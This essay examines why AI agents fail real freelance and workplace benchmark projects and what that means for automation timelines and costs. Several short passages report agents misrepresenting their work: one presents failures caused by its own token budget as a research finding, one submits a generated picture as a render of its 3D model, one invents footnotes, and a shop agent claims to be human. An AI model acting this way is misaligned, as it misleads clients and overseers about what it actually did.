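*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer support agents for a simulated computer parts store. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs," but the brand was listed in the database as "VortexLabs," so a search for it returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max concluded that the store did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

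Either a search tool that ignored spaces or a more persistent model would have prevented this mistake. If blame means the share of failures that a fix would prevent, the tool and the model each get 100% of the blame. The eight-second video could be the opposite case. If the agent needed both a larger budget and the idea of joining clips, neither fix alone would have helped, and each would get 0%.

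The same thing can happen across many projects. The table gives two invented sets of 100 failures.

| What would rescue the project | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| A better model, but not a better setup | 20 | 10 |
| A better setup, but not a better model | 10 | 5 |
| Either one alone | 50 | 5 |
| Only both together | 10 | 60 |
| Neither, even together | 10 | 20 |

In Set A, a better model would rescue 70 of the 100 failed projects and a better setup would rescue 60, which adds up to 130%. In Set B, a better model would rescue 15 and a better setup 10, but making both changes would rescue 80. The variance shares from a crossed experiment add up to 100%, but they divide the differences between scores, not the failures.

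A tester who tried only one change at a time on Set B would wrongly conclude that most of those projects could not succeed. When neither a better model nor a better setup helps on its own, the next run should combine them.

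## What do well-equipped agents still get wrong?

In the July 2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index, agents had long sessions, extra software and a critic, but the best one, Fable 5, still failed more than four in five projects. A missing program or a spending cap may explain some of those failures, but the published examples mostly show faults in work that the agent had the means to do properly.

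Well-equipped agents still make roughly four kinds of mistakes. They can misread an image, screen or recording, choose badly where the brief leaves a choice open, fail to notice that their own work is wrong, or overlook something the client asked for. One deliverable may have several of these faults, and it is often debatable which came first.

### Nearly good enough

One client in the July tests wanted to see an engagement ring with its rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends. The agent had to make a 3D model of the new ring from a reference photo and a table of specifications, with photorealistic renders in rose gold and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety considered Fable 5's ring much better than any earlier agent's, but still unprofessional. The prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a rounded, low-effort design.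 The sandbox had Blender and FreeCAD, and either program can make a better prong.

Another client sent a scanned plan, site photos and measurements, and asked for a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 returned an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. Its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A render should be made from the 3D model so that the client sees the actual design, but this picture showed a room that was in none of the other files.

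The third published example was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recorded voiceover as the only input. The newer models' animation was smoother and followed the voiceover better. The testers still judged that none of Fable 5's deliverables for these three jobs would pass as finished work. The jobs are illustrations rather than a random sample.

Epoch AI found similar near misses when it tested agents on its own staff's work for its Epoch Automation Reports series. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch AI then scored the work with a rubric of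 what it would expect from an employee.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average score of 65% on the rubric. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to an agent. At 65%, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

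The rubric items the agents met may be the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean that they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The score also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which the researchers removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 had just scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169.

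OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards," which is hard to reconcile with Hong's result. However, Epoch AI's standard may be higher than the industry's, and 11 tasks at one organization are a narrow test. A single attempt without comments is also stricter than the way Epoch AI's staff work. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho mentions in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that his drafts normally get a lot of comments from colleagues.

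### Perception

Agents still can't do some work that takes a skilled professional little time. The Center for AI Safety gives two examples, transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game. Both depend on hearing or seeing accurately at every moment, though neither needs hundreds of steps or much planning. These failures are the strongest argument that the limit is in the model, since a longer session or a better prompt does not help an agent that can't hear which note the pianist played.

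Ho ran into perception problems in February 2026 when he asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter platform. Claude, working through a browser extension, clicked the File menu and then reported that no window had opened, although Ho could see it. On a second try, it scrolled down the article and read the text from screenshots. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas did copy the main text, but put the cursor in the wrong place and made up the footnotes. At the time, according to Epoch AI, METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its main set of tasks.

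Agents have since become much better at reading screens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on its subset of OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which agents play the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire, which requires long stretches of accurate clicking on the screen. Within six months, leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

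A harness can also replace some of an agent's visual work with measurements or direct access to software. A program can calculate whether two parts of a 3D model touch, or whether a wall is as long as the floor plan requires. Pitch-detection software could supply the notes for music, and a direct connection to Google Docs would have let Claude avoid the menus. Measurement works for anything that can be expressed as a number, but it would help much less with the ring, because a prong can have valid dimensions and still look cheap.

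Poor perception is therefore probably causing fewer failures when agents operate programs, but is more persistent where the client is paying for how something looks or sounds. Even there, it is hard to distinguish from poor taste. Fable 5 may not have detected that its prongs were crude, or it may have detected this and accepted them as good enough.

### Judgment

The Slay the Spire results show that an agent can read the screen well enough and still choose badly. At the game's hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its games and GPT-6 Astra won 17%. Mantell and Stewart put the best human players at about 85%. The agent clicks on the same kind of screen at every difficulty, so misreading the screen can't explain most of the drop in win rate at harder settings.

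On paid work, agents in Epoch AI's October tests similarly did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) tested models on 40 complete projects and likewise found that most recent models did well on the structured parts. In one of Epoch AI's open-ended tasks, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic. It had many examples of the organization's style, but it crammed in so much information that the chart failed to communicate. An Epoch AI designer with the same task produced something clean and simple.

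Tool access was clearly not the problem in *EpiBench*, a LatchBio benchmark that tests how well agents analyze epigenomic data, which describe how cells switch genes on and off. According to the company, agents often picked the right tools, read the right files and calculated useful intermediate values, but then submitted an answer that the data did not support. Some tasks required them to set aside a common assumption from the scientific literature because the files supported a different answer.

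A larger computing budget does not reliably fix poor judgment either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a method for training AI models. Their results were compared with those of a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on that technique. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, their best efforts reached 15% of its gains. The test covers only one technique, and inventing training methods is far harder than most freelance work, but few clients would give an agent that much to spend.

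An agent's poor judgment may reflect a lack of context. A designer who has worked at Epoch AI for a year has seen colleagues reject cluttered charts, while an agent in its first hour has seen only finished charts, which don't show what the designers left out. Freelance projects provide even less context, because the agent has to infer the client's taste from the brief and can't ask about it. A harness could supply rejected drafts, past corrections and a written style guide.

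Ho's experience only partly supports this reply. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey results, he thought that it lacked context about his preferences and that its data analysis and graphs were weak. After he gave it about 40 comments over two rounds, the new version had the graphs and links he had asked for, but also new errors, and he concluded that he would rather start from scratch. Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and a newer one might make better use of the same comments.

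Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a test in which models played the same complex board game repeatedly. Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from the experience. If that also applies to design work, agents can't be relied on to build up context by themselves over many jobs, and someone has to write the lessons down before a harness can pass them on.

Epoch AI could test whether Fable 5.2 mainly lacked context by giving it the cluttered chart, the designer's version and a short explanation of the difference, then asking for a graphic on another subject. A good result would mean that it did.

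Poor judgment probably accounts for a growing share of the remaining failures. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, after early use of the model, that its weak points are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. That is one person's impression, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's results, in which agents succeeded at clearly defined tasks before open-ended ones.

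### Self-checking

In one of Epoch AI's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues report that the agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Brand and Burnham suspected a similar mistake in the first Remote Labor Index tests, where a limit in the setup was mistaken for a limit in the model.

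The agent had chosen the budget itself and could have inspected the empty answers, so it had all the information it needed. So did GPT-5.5 in the bathroom case. It had called the image generator itself, so it did not need sharper vision to know that the picture was not a render of its 3D model. These failures are harder to blame on the equipment, because an agent that has the evidence in its own log and does not question its result seems to be limited by the model.

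Simple automatic checks could catch both mistakes. A rule could stop an experiment whenever more than a few percent of runs come back empty, and a script could render the 3D file again and compare the result with the submitted picture. Both checks would work with today's models, so the mistakes could be seen as harness failures. But a programmer has to think of each check in advance, and the client would still have a malformed bathroom even if the script caught the fake picture.

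A second AI that reviews the work is a more general solution, and the July harness included one. That reviewer's track record is not public, but the Center for AI Safety has measured how well a similar agent replaces human judges. This automated judge opened the AI agent's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI agent's work. The testers first set its passing threshold on work by Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max, so that its overall pass rate matched the human judges'. They then applied it to two models it had not judged before.

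| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The close match on the earlier models is weaker evidence of the automated judge's accuracy than it looks, because the testers chose the threshold to produce it. Even when the totals match, the judge may have passed the wrong projects. For GPT-5.5, it passed about 43 projects and the human judges passed 15, so at least 28 of its approvals were mistakes. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of its roughly 45 approvals were mistakes.

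The testers' explanation is that judging a deliverable takes much the same skills as making it. The judge has to open the files in the right program, operate that program well and assess the result as a client would. Discovering that GPT-5.5's render was fake required opening the 3D project and inspecting the geometry, which a judge with poor computer skills won't do.

The harness may also have contributed to the overestimate. Revising until a critic approves favors work that looks good to an AI, even if a person would reject it. The four earlier models apparently had no critic. Running the automated judge on deliverables that Opus 4.8 made without a critic would show how much the critic matters.

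The automated judge was still useful for comparing models because its ranking was close to the human one (rank correlation 0.90). The gap was much smaller on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where the automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. AI review seems more reliable for some kinds of work than others, and 3D scenes and animations are probably among the hardest to review.

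This weakens the case that more AI review would fix many of the failed Remote Labor Index projects. A human reviewer would catch more errors, but then the agent would no longer be doing the whole job.

### Missed requirements

Agents miss some of the many small requirements in long briefs. When Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, the new site worked, but its predictions were far from the original's and it lacked a feature for comparing two sets of parameters. The first draft of Opus 4.5's article left out some of the survey questions it was supposed to discuss.

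JobBench measures this kind of failure more systematically. Li and colleagues built its 130 tasks from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like an AI to take over. In one task, the agent works as a reporter's assistant and must compare several years of water-quality records with government guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits, and identify the communities most at risk. Tasks come with about four files on average, and the files may contradict each other. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no grading criteria, grouped into chains. The agent earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct figure reached by the wrong method earns nothing.

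On the 65 harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code earned the most credit, with 45.9% of the total available, followed by GPT-5.5 in Codex with 42.7%. The chains of criteria probably make the work look worse than it was. If an agent met each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a chain of four only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A client who needs all four criteria met would judge the work similarly.

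The agents scored low because they struggled to meet all of a task's requirements in the same run, not because the requirements were impossible. Across all the sampled runs, 95.4% of the requirements were met by at least one agent. That figure is high partly because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which the agents had together met more than 90% of the requirements, but it still shows that nearly every requirement was achievable with this kind of equipment.

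JobBench used an AI model to grade the work and checked its scores against those of a stronger AI judge. The scores were nearly the same, though this does not prove that people would agree with either judge. JobBench's grader may be less prone to the errors of the Remote Labor Index's automated judge because its criteria refer to specific numbers and facts, which are much easier for an AI to verify than how a bathroom looks.

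A better harness might keep agents from forgetting requirements by turning the brief into a checklist at the start and blocking submission until the agent has dealt with every item. JobBench tested several models in more than one harness, so it offers some evidence on how much a harness helps.

| Model | Developer's harness | OpenCode | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.9% | 34.6% | 33.1% |
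| GPT-5.2 | 34.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 32.3% | 29.1% | 28.0% |

All three models scored highest in their developer's own product (Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for Opus 4.5), four to seven points above their scores in the weakest harness. Some of that gap may be luck, and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in Claude Code (36.7%) as in OpenClaw (36.6%). Newer models made a bigger difference, raising the score within Claude Code from 21.9% with Opus 4 to 45.9% with Opus 4.7.

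Swapping one general-purpose harness for another only partly tests the checklist idea. The to-do lists in Codex and Claude Code are the closest thing to such a checklist, but the model writes them and can leave out the same requirement it later forgets. A list written by the client would be a stronger aid. JobBench's one-hour limit may also have lowered the agents' scores, so the scores may reflect time pressure as well as what the agents would overlook even with ample time.

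The Center for AI Safety found no sign that agents do worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. Pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the freelancer's working time increased. This suggests that agents don't fail mainly because they lose track of things during long jobs. However, agents passed so few projects that a modest decline could go undetected. If the projects were split into four equal groups, for example, Fable 5's 38 passes would average only nine or ten per group.

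On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, the models in the June analysis failed all the longest tasks. The difference probably comes from the mix of work. A long OSWorld 2.0 task has more steps of a similar kind, while a long freelance project may be a piece of digital art or a program that took a person many hours but takes an agent minutes. Agents can also fail completely at jobs that are short for a person, such as music transcription. The freelancer's hours are therefore a poor guide to how hard a job will be for an agent, although long jobs can still be hard for other reasons. The College Fix reported, for instance, that Fable 5 completed none of the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

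The flat pass rate on freelance work suggests that memory features and longer sessions would not be enough on their own. They could help when an agent forgets an instruction or runs out of time, but agents fail most of the short projects too.

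## What does each explanation imply for automation in the next few years?

Fable 5.2 failed 141 of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. How soon agents can do that work depends partly on why they fail now. If setup is the main barrier, existing models should get better results quickly once firms give them better software and harnesses. If the model is the main barrier, new models should do better in most harnesses. If how well the model and harness work together matters most, progress should come from companies that develop both together.

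| Main barrier | When results improve | Who gains most | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Whenever someone improves the equipment, even with an old model | Firms that invest in integration | An older model gains little in a much better setup |
| Model | With each new release | Anyone who pays for the new model | A new model does better in only one harness |
| Pairing | When a developer updates both together | Customers of integrated products | New models do just as well in other companies' harnesses |

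Small gains will not settle which explanation is right. If testers reran Fable 5.2 with better equipment and 50 projects changed result between the two runs, the new run would need about 16 more passes than the old one, a rise of seven percentage points, before luck became an unlikely explanation for the gain.

Most of the known gains have come with new models. Fable 5.2 passed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, while Opus 4.5 passed only nine after the first equipment upgrades. Integration can still be worth paying for. Scripts that make up for a model's weaknesses may lose their value, but every new model will still need the firm's files, accounts and style rules. A firm that has already organized them can use the next release sooner than competitors that haven't.

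### Early forecasts of gains without a new model

Forecasters expected large gains from setup before the Remote Labor Index existed. In 2023, Tom Davidson and co-authors surveyed cheap ways to improve a trained model, including better prompts, tools, scaffolds and routines that pick the best of several answers. They expressed each benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement on a benchmark. The gain was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some.

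Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called this kind of progress "unhobbling" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models had a lot of ability they could not yet use, and that removing the obstacles would lead to something like a remote worker by about 2027. He also thought such a worker might arrive before companies had finished integrating weaker models, which would make the economic effect abrupt.

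Both ideas include changes to the model as well as to its setup. Aschenbrenner counted training on human feedback, which changes the weights, as unhobbling, and some of the techniques in the 2023 survey need extra training. Techniques can also move from the setup into the model. Users once had to prompt models to reason step by step, and developers now train models to do it. If a harness feature works well this year, next year's models may be able to do the same thing without it.

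Agents now have many of the things Aschenbrenner thought they lacked, such as tools, long sessions and the ability to operate a computer. They have become much more useful, as he predicted. But Opus 4.5 had many of these things and still failed 96% of the freelance projects, so adding them was not enough for the models of 2025.

### Anthropic's shop before and after better tools

Anthropic has tried giving an agent better tools in a real but very small business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that builds tests for AI agents, had an agent called Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, by the developer and writer Simon Willison, describes the first setup. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with instructions to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and control prices.

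Claudius, the Claude agent that ran a store for Anthropic, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that Anthropic still thought such agents could handle real business tasks with better tools and support.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item, so it was less likely to accidentally sell at a loss.

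One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery date before replying to a request. In the first phase, it had tended to offer a low price and an optimistic date. Under the new instructions, prices went up and waits got longer, but the offers became realistic.

Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic introduced a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and control discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up an item's whole price, while discounts gave up only part. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. It notes that Cash and Claudius had many of the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. A critic agent that runs on the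 worker's own model could have the same problem. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more successful, probably because its job was clearly separate.

These results fit the setup explanation but do not establish it, because Anthropic also replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5, and kept adjusting the setup. The customers, who were employees, also got tired of pressing for deals. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, would have shown how much each change contributed.

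The remaining failures had less to do with tools. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like a friend instead of a business owner. Stricter prompts reduced the unwise discounts, so changes to the setup could correct some of these problems, but someone had to notice each one before writing a rule against it.

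The experiment suggests that good records and fixed procedures can make an agent much more dependable at routine work in other small businesses. It gives less reason to expect these measures to protect the agent from unusual requests or from people who want to exploit it.

### Developing the model and the harness together

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated Codex to make computer use faster. The company says the two changes together let the agent finish tasks on Mind2Web, a web browsing test, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The pairing explanation predicts this kind of progress. However, the figure measures speed, not success, and OpenAI does not say how much faster the agent would be with only the new model or only the new harness.

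A customer statement on the same page supports the opposite conclusion. The makers of the coding agent Devin put GPT-6 Astra into their own harness on launch day and reported their best results yet on an internal testing benchmark, with improvements "right out of the box." This is weak evidence because companies choose which testimonials to publish, but it suggests that customers can get much of a new model's benefit without the developer's own harness.

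If a model had to be paired with its developer's own harness to work well, a few developers could sell the only agents worth buying, and a firm that changed suppliers would have to replace both the model and the harness. If new models work well in any harness, independent products can keep up by switching to the best model. In the harness comparisons on office and professional tasks, developers' own products were sometimes several points better and sometimes worse, which suggests their advantage is too small and uneven to shut out competitors.

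### Learning on the job and faster AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes the main barrier is in the models, but he now expects it to fall soon. He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. A new employee improves with practice and correction, while a model has at most some notes from earlier jobs.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) explained why he had changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

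He bases this partly on how fast AI has advanced in mathematics and partly on its growing role in AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Patel argues that AI research suits current models because computers can check many of its results, so agents can try large numbers of ideas and keep the ones that work.

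In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects a year of automated research to improve models as much as the whole period from GPT-3 to GPT-6 did. This new forecast does not depend on better harnesses or tools for existing models. He still considers current models worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor."

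Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that AI can improve without cheating, and that this is most of the work. Her objection especially applies to freelance design, because no simple formula captures whether a ring looks professional. Patel answers that better learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for images too.

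The freelance results partly support each of them. Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects, so progress has clearly spread beyond checkable work. It has also spread unevenly, since GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on a computer-aided design test but passed only about a fifth of the freelance projects. The path Patel describes is possible, but an advance in mathematics or coding is not enough to predict when animation will see an equal advance.

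Other researchers disagree even more widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. But Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by next year. That would be evidence about paid work too, because playtesting a real-time game is one of the short jobs that agents still can't do.

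### Reliability and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change, even if models keep improving quickly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will.

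On this view, the setup explanation is too optimistic if it reduces integration to installing programs. A design firm can buy an agent a Photoshop license in a day, but may need much longer to decide who answers for the agent's mistakes, which client files it can open and when a person has to approve its work. The firm would still have to make those decisions if it had a better model.

Unreliable agents make such decisions harder. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that a success rate alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same kinds of task from one that fails at random. A client could give the predictable agent only the jobs it does well.

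*New Paper* summarizes tests of agents based on 14 models, released over 18 months, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. They report that accuracy had improved substantially but reliability only modestly. Most agents coped well with crashed servers but did much worse when the researchers rephrased a request. On one of the two benchmarks, most models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance.

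Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which now covers 24 months of models, still finds only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on highly structured tasks and hardly any on open-ended ones. That is discouraging for freelance work, which is mostly open-ended, though neither benchmark involves design or animation.

The researchers acknowledge that if the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect getting from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as getting from 90% to 99%. They also think agents working alone in high-stakes settings need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Few logos or product animations need anything close to that. A client who looks at every logo before using it can tolerate many bad ones, as long as they are cheap to make and easy to spot.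 Unreliability is therefore a weaker barrier to automating freelance work than to automating a hospital or factory.

Narayanan and Patel disagree most clearly about AI that improves itself. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example through self-improving AI. But he also argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. So even if Patel is right about research, Narayanan would expect jobs to change more slowly than models.

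### Delegation before full replacement

Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI expect people to delegate tasks to agents well before agents replace whole jobs. They compare this to programming, where coding agents already write much of the code and people spend more of their time planning and checking. They expect a similar shift even if agents score near-perfectly on the Remote Labor Index, because each project in the index comes with a clear brief and everything needed to complete it. Much of a designer's job is working with the client to get to that point.

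Hong and colleagues add that the change should happen one task at a time, as agents' work on each task becomes good enough to use without repairs. A modest improvement to the model or the setup can therefore have a large effect if many tasks are just below that point.

Office work may reach that point before multimedia work does, so an employer may be able to delegate contract analysis much sooner than a product video. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, lists a top score of 75.5% on its banking, consulting and law tasks, compared with 30% in February 2026. Mercor has changed the benchmark since then, so the size of the rise is uncertain. But Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on those tasks and only 21.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

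Firms can also use AI in ways that keep people involved. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that full automation is only one direction AI can take, and that too much research aims at it. An agent that fails most projects alone might still be very useful to a freelancer who can correct it halfway through. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure that, since agents in the test get no help.

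Early data from the freelance market show that work is changing, but give little evidence that AI is replacing freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found shifting demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher on AI-related postings than on others in the same line of work. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, and hired freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The larger budgets seem to reflect bigger jobs more than better pay.

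These figures compare kinds of posting, so they do not show that AI caused the differences. The price and hours data also end in April 2026, when the best published automation rate was about 4%, so they can't show how clients will respond to an agent that passes 41% of projects.

### What an accepted project costs

An agent that can do a job must also be cheap enough to use. Dividing the spending cap in the July 2026 tests by the success rate gives a rough upper limit on what the testers spent on agents per accepted project.

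| Agent | Cap per project | Success rate | Maximum per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | about $950 |

The freelancers' mean price was $633. At the maximum, Opus 4.8 would cost slightly less than that, and Fable 5 would cost about 50% more. Both would be far too expensive for a typical job, since the freelancers' median price was $200.

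These figures are upper bounds because they assume every run spent its whole budget. The Center for AI Safety chose the caps so that agents would not reach them on too many projects. If Fable 5 spent an average of $75, half its cap, an accepted project would cost about $475. In the first round, agents used about 8% of their limit, but the July agents probably used a much larger share because they worked longer and had a critic.

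The same calculation gives a rule for deciding when to try an agent. Suppose a client always tries the agent first and hires a freelancer if the work is unacceptable. The attempt costs c, checking it costs k, and the agent succeeds with probability p. On average, the client saves money if

freelancer's price > (c + k) / p

If checking costs nothing, the right-hand side is the cost per accepted project. At full spending, trying Fable 5 first would pay off only on jobs worth more than about $950. This assumes that the agent does as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, and that the client can accept the delay when it fails.

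But checking costs money, and it costs more per accepted project when the agent fails often. Judges in the first round took an average of 11.4 minutes per judgment. If the client's time is worth $50 an hour, checks of that length add about $60 to each accepted project from Fable 5 and $114 to each one from Opus 4.8. If a proper check takes an hour, they add about $320 and $600, which brings the maximum for either agent to about twice the freelancers' mean price. Clients may well need longer than the judges, who could compare the agent's work with a professional's version.

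If their failures were more predictable, agents could be much cheaper to use even at the same success rate. A client who knew in advance which projects Fable 5 would pass could use it only for those and pay at most $150 each, plus the cost of a check. An agent that flagged its own failures would also save money, because nobody would have to inspect that work.

Failed work may also have some value, which the estimate leaves out. A jeweler might fix the prongs on Fable 5's ring in less time than it would take to model a new one. For other projects, repairing the agent's work could take longer than starting over.

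The July prices are already out of date. Fable 5.2 succeeds far more often, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1. Anthropic has not published a budget for its Remote Labor Index result, but with the same $150 cap, the cost per accepted project would be at most about $364, well below the mean human price but still above the median.

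Low-paid jobs may therefore be among the last where the most capable models are worth their price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, and they built their benchmark around high-value fields such as chip design and finance. Mowshowitz adds that for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5. A client commissioning a $200 logo could start with a cheaper model, and would gain more from a lower price or a less wasteful harness than from a new top score on the leaderboard.
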